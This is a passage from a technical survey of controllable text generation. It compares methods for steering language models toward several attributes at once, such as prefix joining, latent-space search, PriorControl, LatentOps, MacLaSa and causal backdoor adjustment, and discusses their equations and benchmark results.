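| Prompts at the input only | 55.5 | 48.2 | 41 |
| Prefixes in every layer | 81.6 | 58.3 | 147 |
| Tailor, mask and renumbering | 83.7 | 74.7 | 40 |
| Prompt Gating | 89.4 | 79.9 | 22 |

Ordinary prefixes failed badly when joined. When the target was negative sentiment and a type of food, only 34.1% of the texts were negative, down from 98.9% with the sentiment prefix alone. Many outputs were fragments of web pages rather than reviews. Qian and colleagues got much better results from joining their prefixes, though they used another model and trained the prefixes differently.

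Prompt Gating had the best scores and stayed fluent, but adding a second attribute lowered its score by 9.5 points, about the same as Tailor's 9.0. Its advantage over Tailor came from stronger control of single attributes. The gates still matter, because without the function that keeps them between 0 and 1, the sentiment score dropped from 84.8 to 76.5 and the food score from 75.0 to 61.0.

Adding verb tense as a third aspect lowered the sentiment score to 76.9 and the food score to 62.7. Adding required keywords as a fourth lowered each score by less than 2 more points.

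### Prefixes fade as the text grows

The text competes for attention too, and it gets longer with every token. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, show that if all positions have the same expected attention score, a prefix of length $l_{\text{pre}}$ in a sequence of total length $l$ gets an expected share of

$$\frac{l_{\text{pre}}}{l}$$

If attention scores are uniform, with a 20-vector prefix and a four-token opening, the prefix's share of attention falls from 23% after 64 generated tokens to 4% after 512. Real scores aren't uniform, but the measured attention closely followed a curve of this shape. The share declines at the same rate under the weaker condition that the prefix's average weight before rescaling never exceeds a fixed multiple of the text's.

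Control also often weakened as texts got longer. In GPT-2 medium, topic accuracy with contrastive prefixes fell from 88.7% at 64 tokens to 69.2% at 512, and sentiment accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.1%. With ordinary prefixes, topic accuracy barely changed (70.8% and 70.3%). The loss is clearest within single texts. Air-Decoding, which reweights tokens much as GeDi does but uses prefixes, produced the right sentiment in 92.5% of the first halves of 512-token texts and 74.9% of the second halves.

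LaPA² counteracts the fading by adding $\alpha \log(l / l_{\text{pre}})$ to the prefix's attention scores, so the boost grows as the text gets longer. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the shares in the example above become 38% and 17%. For contrastive prefixes at 512 tokens, LaPA² raised topic accuracy from 69.2% to 73.9%, recovering about a quarter of the lost accuracy, but perplexity rose from 22.8 to 33.4. Diluted attention may therefore be only part of the problem. Once a text has drifted off topic, its own words also make an off-topic continuation more likely.

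Fading was harder to see in larger models. With the written instruction "Very nontoxic:", the average toxicity score of LLaMA-2 13B was 38.2 at 64 tokens and 36.5 at 512. All these tests controlled one attribute at a time. Two joined prefixes would each start with a smaller share of attention, so each could lose less of it before control failed.

Trained modules outside the attention weights avoid this competition. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, join modules that add a small trained correction to a layer's output:

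$$h = W_0 x + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\alpha_i}{r_i}\, \Delta W_i\, x$$

$W_0$ holds the model's fixed weights, $\Delta W_i$ is the correction from module $i$, and $\alpha_i / r_i$ sets its strength. Adding a second module doesn't shrink the first's term, and the corrections apply at every token, however long the text is.

On Llama 3.1 8B, summing three sentiment modules trained on different review datasets gave 94.7% accuracy across those datasets, compared with 92.3% for the best single module and 89.2% for averaging the three outputs. All three modules push toward the same sentiment, so summing them also strengthens that push, which may account for much of the gain. Combining sentiment with a correlated topic is harder because summing the modules also adds any leakage.

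## Searching a latent space for texts that share all attributes

Methods that join prefixes or sum modules add or average the effects of the attributes. Gu and colleagues argue that averaging is a reason joint control fails, because the average of two attributes can fall where few texts have either one. Their system turns the training texts into points in a latent space, then searches for a region where texts with each of the desired attributes lie close together.

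### Why the midpoint can miss the overlap

In a latent space, the texts with one attribute form a cloud of points. According to Gu and colleagues, a controller trained on a single attribute learns roughly where the center of that attribute's cloud is. Combining two controllers therefore gives a point about midway between the two centers. This point lies where the clouds overlap if both are symmetrical, but it can lie outside both if they are lopsided.

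Suppose a hypothetical latent space has only two dimensions. It contains 100 business articles, with 90 ordinary ones at (0, 0) and ten cheerful ones at (5, 10). It also contains 100 positive film reviews, with 90 at (10, 0) and ten, all of films about business, at (5, 10). The two centers are

$$0.9\,(0,0) + 0.1\,(5,10) = (0.5,\ 1), \qquad 0.9\,(10,0) + 0.1\,(5,10) = (9.5,\ 1)$$

and the midpoint is (5, 1). The nearest text is 5.1 units from there, and the overlap is 9 units away. Changing the weights doesn't help, because every weighted average of the centers lies on the line through them, where the second coordinate is always 1.

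Gu and colleagues found similar shapes when they projected their own latent space onto two dimensions. The clouds for world news, sport, and science and technology were lopsided, with long, sparse tails, and world news also had a separate cluster. Sport overlapped with each sentiment only in a thin region at the edges, and the midpoint fell outside that region. Science and technology overlapped much more with both sentiments. These projections are only suggestive, since a cloud that looks symmetrical in two dimensions can be lopsided in the other 766.

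### Building the space

The encoder is BERT-base, a language model designed to represent text rather than generate it. It turns each training text into a vector of 768 numbers. A small network converts this vector into a prefix for GPT-2 medium, whose weights stay fixed. The prefix has 20 positions, each with a key and a value in each of the 24 layers, for a total of 983,040 numbers. The network can convert any point in the latent space into a prefix, including points that match no training text.

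Three losses shape the space. The *reconstruction loss* trains the encoder and the small network so that GPT-2 can recover each text $x_i$ from its vector $h_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\sum_i \log p_{LM}\bigl(x_i \mid \mathrm{MLP}(h_i + \lambda \varepsilon_i)\bigr)$$

MLP is the small network, $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise and $\lambda$ scales the noise. The noise makes the decoder less sensitive to small changes in the vector. Gu and colleagues don't want perfect reconstruction, because the vector should hold a text's attributes rather than its exact wording.

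The *classification loss* separates attributes of the same aspect, such as positive and negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the text's one labeled attribute, and each aspect has its own classifier.

Reviews and news differ so much that an encoder could easily put them in separate parts of the space, leaving no overlap to find. The *aspect-gap loss* pulls them together by penalizing the distance between the average vectors of every two aspects:

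$$\mathcal{L}_G = \sum_{s<t} \lVert \bar h_s - \bar h_t \rVert$$

where $\bar h_s$ is the average over all texts labeled for aspect $s$. The total loss is $0.5\,\mathcal{L}_R + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_C + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_G$.

The gap loss has a weakness when attributes are correlated. If half the reviews but most of the news articles are negative, the two averages should differ in sentiment. The loss pulls them together anyway, which could blur a difference the encoder needs to preserve.

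### The search, step by step

1. Sample points at random and measure each one's distance to the nearest text with each target attribute. Keep the 1,000 points with the smallest average distance.
2. For each of these candidates, find the $K$ nearest texts with each target attribute and average them separately for each attribute.
3. Move the candidate to the weighted average of the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 15 times.
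5. Take the ten candidates closest to their neighbors, choose one at random and turn it into a prefix.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the update

$$h \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a \omega_a\, \operatorname{mean}\bigl(\text{$K$ nearest texts with attribute } a\bigr)}{\sum_a \omega_a}$$

where $\omega_a$ is the weight of attribute $a$.

In the two-dimensional example with $K = 10$, a candidate at (5, 7) moves to (5, 10) and stays there, because the ten nearest business articles and the ten nearest positive reviews are all at that point. For a candidate at (5, 1), the nearest neighbors are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), so it moves to (5, 0) and gets stuck. Step 1 makes this less likely, because (5, 7) is 3 units from the nearest text of each kind and (5, 1) is 5.1 units away. With $K = 100$, the neighbors are the entire dataset, so every candidate moves straight to the midpoint.

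The search still requires choosing weights. Gu and colleagues set them by hand for each combination, trying up to eight settings. They used 2:12:1 for positive, world and non-toxic, and 3:1:3 for negative, science and non-toxic. They say this was practical because generating and scoring the texts for a combination took two minutes, so they apparently tuned the weights on the same scores they report. They ran PPLM and GeDi mostly with the original settings, so tuning may account for part of the new system's lead.

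### From one attribute to a combination

On the eight-combination test, the search averaged 87.4 across the three aspects, compared with 81.4 for GeDi and 81.3 for contrastive prefixes trained together. Its scores also varied less between combinations, with a standard deviation of 10.9, compared with 14.7 for GeDi and 16.5 for the prefixes. Human raters also rated it higher than GeDi, at 3.47 versus 2.96 out of 5 for sentiment and 3.39 versus 2.72 for topic.

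Both older systems did worse with combinations than with single attributes. GeDi scored 70.7 on positive sentiment alone and an average of 61.0 when it also had to control topic and toxicity. Contrastive prefixes scored 93.5 on business alone but 41.7 when the text also had to be positive. The search scored 91.7 on business in that combination. Each cell below gives the sentiment score, then the topic score.

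| Combination (all non-toxic) | GeDi | Contrastive prefixes | Latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, world | 94.7 / 80.0 | 65.5 / 80.6 | 69.7 / 71.7 |
| Negative, sport | 84.2 / 74.8 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 78.6 / 80.0 |
| Negative, business | 94.9 / 75.7 | 56.0 / 79.2 | 99.9 / 96.7 |
| Negative, science | 90.6 / 80.1 | 90.0 / 93.3 | 92.8 / 98.0 |
| Positive, world | 53.7 / 61.4 | 93.5 / 64.8 | 80.5 / 58.0 |
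| Positive, sport | 60.5 / 74.3 | 41.8 / 78.5 | 84.7 / 86.6 |
| Positive, business | 57.6 / 54.3 | 87.4 / 41.7 | 87.6 / 91.7 |
| Positive, science | 72.3 / 90.2 | 93.6 / 86.7 | 99.7 / 96.1 |

Gu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the content of the news. World and business news is often about war, famine or inflation, so few articles in either category are positive. They give these examples rather than a count, but GeDi's topic scores fit the explanation well. When the target sentiment switches from negative to positive, GeDi's topic score falls by 19 points on world news and 21 on business, barely falls on sport, and rises on science.

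The sentiment scores of the contrastive prefixes suggest the opposite. If business news leaned negative, negative business news should be easy to generate, but the prefixes scored 56.0 on sentiment for it and 87.4 for positive business news. The sentiment classifier was trained on Yelp reviews and may not recognize a report of falling profits as negative. The search also had trouble with world news of either sentiment, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

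Some high scores may be misleading. For negative sentiment combined with the science and technology topic, the sample from the search is a complaint about a film with no plot, and it mentions technology only in a remark about the sound system. The topic classifier has only four news categories, so it must assign every film review to one of them. If it tends to label them science and technology, a system can score well on that topic by writing film reviews. The search is especially prone to this problem because it looks for places where reviews and news articles lie close together.

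### How many neighbors, and which losses matter

The number of neighbors $K$ had a large effect:

| $K$ | 1 | 3 | 20 | 150 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 78.8 | 85.0 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.5 |

No attribute has more than 5,000 training texts, so at $K = 5{,}000$ the search averages all the texts with each attribute and returns the weighted midpoint of the centers. The latent space and decoder are the same at every $K$, so the 12-point gap between $K = 200$ and $K = 5{,}000$ is the best evidence that the midpoint is a poor choice. The midpoint also scored about the same as joining separately trained contrastive prefixes (77.2), as expected if the diagnosis is correct.

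With very few neighbors, a single mislabeled or unusual text can pull the search toward it. But the scores don't rise smoothly to a peak, and $K = 3$ does better than $K = 150$. The weights may also give $K = 200$ an advantage if Gu and colleagues tuned them at that setting.

Removing the gap loss lowered the average from 87.4 to 80.9. Sentiment fell from 86.7 to 71.6 and perplexity rose from 28.4 to 71.5, probably because the search ended in the sparse area between reviews and news. Non-toxicity improved from 90.7 to 95.3, perhaps because most reviews and news articles are harmless wherever the search ends.

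Without the classification loss, the average dropped to 62.3 and the text was barely readable, with a perplexity of 473. Sentiment averaged 49.1 with a standard deviation of 49.8. Scores range from 0 to 100, so nearly every combination must have scored close to 0 or close to 100. The system probably wrote with the same sentiment whatever the target.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method would do poorly with only a few labeled examples, because it needs many to map the space. It is also sensitive to bias in the data. When the datasets for different aspects have very different content, the gap loss pulls their vectors together while the reconstruction loss favors keeping them apart, and the search may find no reliable overlap. Small training batches worsen the problem because the system estimates each aspect's center from one batch at a time.

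### PriorControl: reshaping the clouds

PriorControl, which the same team introduced in *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022), transforms the space so that the search can use symmetrical clouds instead of lopsided ones. It adds a *normalizing flow*, a neural network made of invertible steps, to the latent space built for the search. The flow maps each latent vector $h$ to a vector $z = F(h)$ in a second, simpler space with the same number of dimensions, and its inverse maps $z$ back to $h$ exactly.

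In the simpler space, each attribute has a Gaussian distribution $\pi(z \mid a)$, a bell-shaped cloud with its own center and width. The density of an attribute in the original space follows from the rule for changing variables:

$$p(h \mid a) = \pi(F(h) \mid a)\,\left|\det \frac{dF}{dh}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around $h$. Training maximizes $\log p(h \mid a)$ over the labeled texts. Without the determinant, the flow could get a high score by squeezing all the texts onto the centers of their clouds.

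PriorControl then takes a weighted average of the attributes' centers, samples a point nearby and runs the flow backwards to get a latent vector for the decoder. Averaging makes sense because the clouds are close to round, so two clouds overlap most at a point on the line between their centers. The determinant is the same for every attribute, so if two attributes, such as business and positive, have equal density at a point $z$ in the simple space, they also have equal density at the corresponding point $h$ in the original space.

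A point balanced between two attributes may have no real text nearby. A Gaussian density is above zero everywhere, so any two Gaussian distributions overlap. If a point is three standard deviations from both centers, its density is only about 1% of the peak for each attribute. PriorControl assumes that such a point still decodes into text with both attributes, even if no training text had both.

PriorControl averaged 89.9 on the eight-combination test, and 92.2 with a further optimization step that looks for denser points while keeping the attributes balanced. Both versions did worse than the earlier search on positive business news. The search had scored 87.6 on sentiment and 91.7 on topic, while PriorControl scored 65.6 and 72.5, or 74.2 and 73.1 with the extra step.

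The distances between the learned clouds make this result harder to explain. Averaged over the five dimensions where the centers differ most, the distance from business to positive was 0.438, and from business to negative it was 0.617. Sport was closer to negative. PriorControl's developers suspect that the flow estimated the density of business texts poorly. They also warn that because all attributes share one flow, an attribute with far more training data can distort the map for the others. The weights still needed tuning by hand, with up to ten trials per combination.

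### LatentOps: following classifiers through the space

Classifiers can also guide a vector towards the overlap directly. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, built LatentOps on a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). A VAE has an encoder and a decoder, like the system above, but its training also pushes the vectors of real texts towards a standard Gaussian distribution. LatentOps trains a small classifier for each aspect on these vectors and combines the classifiers in an *energy*, which is low when a vector has all the target attributes:

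$$E(a \mid z) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log p(a_i \mid z)$$

Here $z$ is a latent vector and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$. With every weight set to 1, lowering the energy is the same as raising the product of the classifiers' probabilities.

LatentOps finds a low-energy vector by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule that specifies how the vector moves at each moment. The general equation, borrowed from diffusion models, is

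$$dz = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\bigl[z + \nabla_z \log p(z) - \nabla_z E(a \mid z)\bigr]\,dt$$

where $\beta(t)$ sets the speed. For a standard Gaussian, $\nabla_z \log p(z)$ is $-z$, which cancels the first term and leaves

$$dz = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\nabla_z E(a \mid z)\,dt$$

Time runs backwards, so $dt$ is negative and the vector moves towards lower energy. The cancellation also removes any pull towards the region of real texts. Only the starting point and the limited running time keep the vector near that region, so LatentOps draws its starting points from a small network trained to imitate the vectors of real texts.

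Liu, Feng and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent, though independence given the latent vector is enough. The reliability of the classifiers is a greater concern. The attributes are supposed to overlap where all the classifiers are confident, but a classifier can also be confident in a region that contains no texts.

LatentOps worked well on attributes that combine freely. On Yelp reviews, with GPT-2 large as the base model, it reached 97% accuracy on sentiment, 92% on tense and 93% on formality when controlling all three. The sentiment and tense classifiers each needed only 200 examples per attribute. Generating 150 sentences took 5.5 seconds, compared with 3,182 seconds for PPLM. The experiments covered only single sentences. On the eight-combination test, LatentOps averaged 81.6 in PriorControl's evaluation, but only 67.6 for topic.

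They also tried the same kind of optimization in the lopsided space built for the search, controlling one attribute at a time. Average sentiment relevance rose only from 88.2 to 89.2, and topic relevance didn't improve (89.7 before, 89.6 after). They attribute this to the classifier's gradient, which gives poor directions because most of the space lies outside the regions where the classifier has learned anything.

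### MacLaSa: pulling the aspects together first

*MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023) keeps LatentOps's energy and differential equation but changes the latent space. It adds the search system's classification and aspect-gap losses to the VAE's training, so that reviews and news articles would lie close together before the classifiers start guiding the vector. LatentOps, by contrast, relies on whatever overlap the VAE produces. However, matching the averages of two aspects doesn't ensure that the right texts overlap, and MacLaSa also assumes that the attributes are independent.

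Ding and colleagues report how often a text has both the requested sentiment (out of two) and the requested topic (out of four), leaving toxicity out of the measure. Drawing random vectors succeeds 13.2% of the time, about the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight combinations.

| System | Sentiment and topic both right | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 18.1% | 25.6 | 0.64 |
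| LatentOps | 44.4% | 26.1 | 0.55 |
| Latent search | 49.8% | 12.5 | 0.28 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 53.0% | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| MacLaSa | 59.2% | 28.2 | 0.60 |
| MacLaSa without the gap loss | 51.2% | 28.5 | 0.62 |

Even the best system failed on two texts in five. The search did much worse here than its earlier scores suggest. Gu and colleagues reported averages of 86.7 for sentiment and 84.8 for topic. If those averages are percentages of texts, at least 71.5% of the texts had both the right sentiment and the right topic. The two tests used different prompts, training sets and classifiers, and the result depends on those choices.

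The search produces text with low perplexity, but the text is repetitive. When the target is negative sentiment and a sports topic, Ding and colleagues show several samples that call something bad and then repeat the word in a phrase about the first round of a competition. The search finds only a few suitable points, so it keeps giving the decoder similar vectors.

The starting point matters as much as the equation suggests. When MacLaSa started from ordinary Gaussian noise instead of imitated text vectors, its success rate fell from 58.2% to 37.8%. In practice, adding a new attribute means retraining the whole VAE, whose training is unstable, and Ding and colleagues still tuned the attribute weights by hand.

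### Latent control in newer systems

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of classifiers that give poor directions. It adds a planning stage to GPT-2 large, in which the model turns random noise into a sentence vector over 50 steps before writing a continuation. A classifier can steer each step. Lovelace and colleagues train this classifier on vectors with varying amounts of noise, so its training examples resemble the vectors it classifies at every step. LatentOps, by contrast, uses one fixed classifier throughout. At similar levels of control, the new system's text was more fluent than that of *DExperts* for both negative sentiment and reduced toxicity, but Lovelace and colleagues tested the two attributes separately.

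In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) control sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense in Yelp reviews through a latent vector with a section for each aspect. When they optimized the vector against the classifiers without keeping it near real texts, it satisfied the classifiers, but the generated text matched the targets no better than guessing.

| How the system chooses the vector | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) |
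|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Classifiers, with a penalty for leaving the training region | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Normalizing flow | 57.2% | 70.0% |
| Predicted average for the combination | 67.7% | 81.7% |

These accuracies are averaged over the four aspects, for combinations that were in the training data. Guessing gives about 42.5%. The vectors optimized against the classifiers alone were 3.3 to 3.7 from the center of the training data, on a scale where the vector of a real review is about 1 from the center.

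The simplest method, which also worked best, trains a small network to predict the average vector of the training reviews that have the requested combination of attributes. These reviews already share all four attributes, so averaging them cancels out their individual peculiarities. In the two-dimensional example, this would mean averaging only the texts at (5, 10), whereas the midpoint averages the centers of two groups that mostly lack each other's attribute. But finding the average for a combination requires texts labeled for every aspect. Bing and Shao had such labels, and their data was designed so that the attributes were independent. The texts in IMDb and AG News are not labeled for every aspect, and their attributes were not made independent.

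## A causal model that adjusts for the correlated attribute

Bing and Shao could average the reviews for a combination because each review had a label for every aspect. In *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, Hu and Li (2022) have labels for a second attribute on only a small share of their training texts, and at least 90% of the texts pair the attribute they want to control with the same value of that second attribute. To address this, they use causal inference, a branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions from records of what people happened to do.

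### Confounders, proxies and the do-operation

*Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) explains the basic problem with a medical example. Socio-economic status affects both which medication patients can get and their general health. Patients on an expensive drug might therefore live longer than others even if the drug did nothing. A variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome is a *confounder*. Researchers often can't measure socio-economic status directly, but they may have indirect measurements of it, called *proxies*, such as each patient's zip code and type of job.

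The conditional probability $p(y \mid t)$ describes the outcomes $y$ of patients who got treatment $t$. The probability $p(y \mid do(t))$ describes the outcomes if someone gave the treatment to patients regardless of their status. Under this *do-operation*, the treatment no longer depends on the confounder. In a randomized trial, the two probabilities are equal because chance decides who gets the drug.

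Hu and Li treat the attribute as the treatment and the text as the outcome. In restaurant reviews, the restaurant's popularity and the customer's tastes could affect both the sentiment and the wording. Nobody records these, but the type of food can serve as a proxy for them.

### Two sums on one corpus

Take a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 reviews, in which the category is the only confounder:

| | Restaurants | Other businesses |
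|---|---|---|
| Positive | 450 | 50 |
| Negative | 50 | 450 |

A model trained to write text $x$ with sentiment $a$ learns a mixture over the categories $z$:

$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\, p(z \mid a)$$

For positive sentiment, the weights $p(z \mid a)$ are 0.9 for restaurants and 0.1 for other businesses, so the model inherits the correlation. *Backdoor adjustment* replaces them with each category's share of the whole corpus:

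$$p(x \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\, p(z)$$

Both weights are now 0.5, for either sentiment.

Suppose the word "menu" appears in 30% of restaurant reviews and 2% of the others, whatever their sentiment. The ordinary sum gives

$$p(\text{menu} \mid \text{positive}) = 0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.272$$

$$p(\text{menu} \mid \text{negative}) = 0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.048$$

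Before adjustment, a neutral word is almost six times as common in praise as in complaints. After adjustment, its frequency is $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.16$ for both sentiments. The same dependence causes leakage into steering vectors, and adjustment removes it just as balanced data would.

Adjustment doesn't remove the corpus's skew toward some categories. If 80% of the corpus were restaurant reviews, 80% of the adjusted model's reviews would be about restaurants, whichever sentiment was requested. Adjustment also doesn't provide joint control, because someone who wants a positive review of a garage still has to control the category. Hu and Li leave controlling several related attributes to future work.

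The sum is also correct only if $z$ satisfies the backdoor criterion, which *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) describes. The variables in $z$ must not be consequences of the treatment, and they must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. If positive reviews also tended to be short for some reason unrelated to category, adjusting for category would not remove that correlation.

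### A latent confounder with a few labels

Because the true confounder is unknown, Hu and Li represent it with the latent vector $z$ of a variational autoencoder, the kind of model that LatentOps also uses. The model factors the joint probability of the text, the attribute, the confounder and the proxy label $c$ as

$$p(x, a, z, c) = p(x \mid a, z)\, p(a \mid z)\, p(c \mid z)\, p_0(z)$$

where $p_0(z)$ is a standard Gaussian. A decoder writes the text from $a$ and $z$, and small networks predict $a$ and $c$ from $z$. An encoder $q$ infers $z$ from the text, the attribute and the proxy. Hu and Li aim at cases where only 1% to 5% of the examples have a proxy label, and they give the encoder a dummy value for the rest. The encoder and decoder both start from the smallest GPT-2.

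Basic training maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{vae} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\bigl[\log p(x \mid a, z) + \lambda_a \log p(a \mid z) + \lambda_c \log p(c \mid z)\bigr] - \lambda_{kl}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

The terms in brackets reward the model for recovering the text, the attribute and the proxy. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the Gaussian. The $\lambda$s are weights, and $\lambda_c$ is zero for texts without a proxy label.

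To write a positive text, the system samples $z$ without regard to sentiment and decodes it with $a$ set to positive. This carries out the adjusted sum by sampling. The samples come from a small network that Hu and Li train to generate vectors like the latent vectors of the whole training set. To rewrite a text, the system infers $z$ from the original, switches $a$ and decodes again. The result is a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what the text would have been with the other value of $a$.

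Louizos and colleagues had built a similar model for medical data, but text is harder to model this way because a review reveals its own sentiment, whereas whether a patient recovered doesn't reveal which drug they took. The encoder can therefore store the sentiment in $z$, which lets the decoder reconstruct the review without using $a$. In that case, switching $a$ would not change the output.

Hu and Li add three objectives that use counterfactuals written during training. The attribute objective requires a classifier to find the new attribute in the rewritten text, which forces the decoder to use $a$. The confounder objective requires the encoder to infer nearly the same $z$ from the rewritten text as from the original, so that the category doesn't change along with the sentiment. The proxy objective applies to texts with a proxy label and requires the $z$ inferred from the rewritten text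 to predict that label too, which makes $z$ carry information about the category.

They warn that the attribute objective is risky by itself, because its classifier was trained on the same correlated data. It may treat "menu" as a sign of praise and reward the decoder for turning a complaint about a garage into a restaurant review. Their sentiment classifier was right only 83% of the time on a balanced test set.

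Biased classifiers can do far worse than that. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 add grammatical mistakes to toxic comments in the training data and to non-toxic comments in the test data. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to make grammar a more useful clue. A toxicity classifier trained on this data was right 6% of the time on the test data, far below guessing. Training it to rely on patterns that held across different groups of comments raised its accuracy to only 16%.

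### Results on deliberately correlated data

For conditional generation, Hu and Li built two datasets with strong correlations. In the first, 90% of restaurant reviews from Yelp are positive and 90% of reviews of other businesses are negative. Of the 510,000 training reviews, 10,000 have a category label, and 1,000 of those go against the correlation. The second dataset has 43,000 online biographies, with gender as the controlled attribute and occupation as the confounder. Hu and Li merged the occupations into two groups that match gender 95% of the time. About 7% of the biographies (3,000) have an occupation label, slightly above the intended range, and 150 of those go against the correlation. All texts in both datasets have at most 20 tokens.

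Control accuracy is the share of generated texts that a separate classifier, trained on unbiased data, assigns to the requested attribute. The bias score is the share of generated texts that pair the category or occupation with the attribute in the same way as the training data. A score of 50% means no correlation.

| Method | Yelp control | Yelp bias | Yelp perplexity | Bios control | Bios bias | Bios perplexity |
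|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional model | 79.1 | 78.7 | 50.4 | 95.5 | 84.7 | 17.0 |
| Same, with guessed confounder labels | 80.3 | 78.9 | 50.8 | 93.3 | 72.3 | 18.5 |
| GeDi | 80.9 | 74.3 | 83.2 | 86.0 | 75.2 | 27.8 |
| Causal model without confounder and proxy objectives | 91.1 | 89.2 | 54.1 | 97.3 | 70.1 | 29.4 |
| Full causal model | 96.3 | 59.8 | 51.3 | 99.2 | 62.4 | 32.0 |

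The fourth row supports the warning about classifiers. On Yelp, the attribute objective alone raised control by 12 points over the ordinary model but also raised bias by more than 10 points. Adding the other two objectives cut the bias by 29 points and improved control further. The simplified version did better on the biographies, where the classifier was also more accurate (91% on balanced data).

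The full model was about as fluent as the ordinary one on Yelp, but its perplexity on the biographies was nearly twice as high. Human raters saw a smaller loss there, giving it 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.43 for the model that used guessed labels. They judged that bias fell from 73% to 56% on Yelp and from 82% to 60% on the biographies. They rated only 100 sentences per system, too few to distinguish 56% from 50%.

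In the rewriting task, the systems had to reverse a review's sentiment without changing its category. The BLEU score measures overlap with the original by counting shared word sequences.

| Method, on correlated Yelp data | Control | Bias | Overlap with original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier autoencoder system | 44.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 132.7 |
| Earlier probabilistic system | 35.3 | 60.2 | 80.1 | 57.7 |
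| Causal model without confounder and proxy objectives | 75.0 | 67.8 | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| Full causal model | 77.0 | 61.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |

The earlier systems often returned the sentence unchanged, so their high overlap doesn't show that they rewrote it well, and their bias scores aren't comparable with the full model's. The full model changed the sentiment far more often, but its overlap of 42.3 suggests that it also changed much of the rest of the sentence.

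On standard Yelp data, which has only restaurant reviews and no planted correlation, the full model reached 91.9% control, compared with 87.9% for the best earlier system. Without the confounder and proxy objectives, the model reached 87.1%. Some of the benefit of these objectives therefore does not come from removing a correlation.

### FAST: changing the training data instead

Hu and Li also suggest reweighting an existing model's texts by $p(a)/p(a \mid z)$, but they didn't test it. The denominator is the *propensity score*, the probability of the attribute given the confounder. In the corpus of 1,000 reviews, each of the 450 positive restaurant reviews gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$, and each of the 50 positive reviews of other businesses gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so both groups have a total weight of 250.

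In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) tried a similar correction on systems that write from an input text and a control code. Here the attribute is correlated with the input. For example, a headline-writing system receives an article and the code "short" or "long", divided at 55 characters. A classifier given only the article correctly predicted whether the original headline was short or long 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common length.

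The writing model also used this clue. BART-base produced a headline of the length specified by the code 89.6% of the time when the code matched the original headline's length, but only 64.1% of the time when it specified the other length. The corresponding rates were 90% and 75% for sentences in meta-reviews, which summarize a paper's peer reviews, and 76% and 65% for search ads. Some articles may be harder to fit into a short headline, so the correlation may not explain the whole gap.

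Chai and colleagues' first repair is to resample the training set with weights of $1/p(a \mid x)$, where $x$ is now the input. A short headline with a propensity of 0.1 is drawn nine times as often as one with 0.9. Their second repair, feedback-aware self-training (FAST), writes new examples:

1. Train a model on the original data with control codes.
2. For each input, have it write an output for every code that the original example lacks.
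3. Discard outputs in which a classifier or a length check doesn't find the requested attribute.
4. Add the rest to the original data and train again.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that followed the code, with all codes tested for each input.

| Method | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Search ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control code only | 78.0 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| GeDi, adapted to use the input | 82.7 | 83.7 | 77.9 |
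| Resampling | 79.0 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| FAST | 82.5 | 87.1 | 80.5 |

Resampling removed more of the correlation than FAST did in two of the three datasets. After resampling, a classifier could predict a headline's length from the article only 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 59% after FAST. But resampling improved control less than FAST did, probably because it repeats the same rare examples while FAST adds new ones. When Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headline examples without repeats, resampling gained 2.3 points over a random sample of the same size.

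Step 3 discarded 25% to 40% of the new outputs, and skipping it lowered control by 7 to 12 points. For meta-reviews and ads, however, the classifier that filtered the training data also scored the results. On ads, human judges found an improvement from 52.1% to 58.4%, about half the gain in the automatic score. FAST took 85 hours to train on the ads, compared with 30 for the ordinary model, but generated text just as fast.

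### Unnamed confounders and empty cells

Both methods work best when someone already knows which correlation to remove. Hu and Li's method needs labels for the confounder, and FAST balances only the attribute given in the control code. The options are worse when the correlation is unknown. Zheng and colleagues used text from GPT-3 to test three training methods meant to ignore unknown correlations. Only one significantly beat ordinary training, on one of two datasets, and only when they tuned it on samples of the kind of text it would be tested on.

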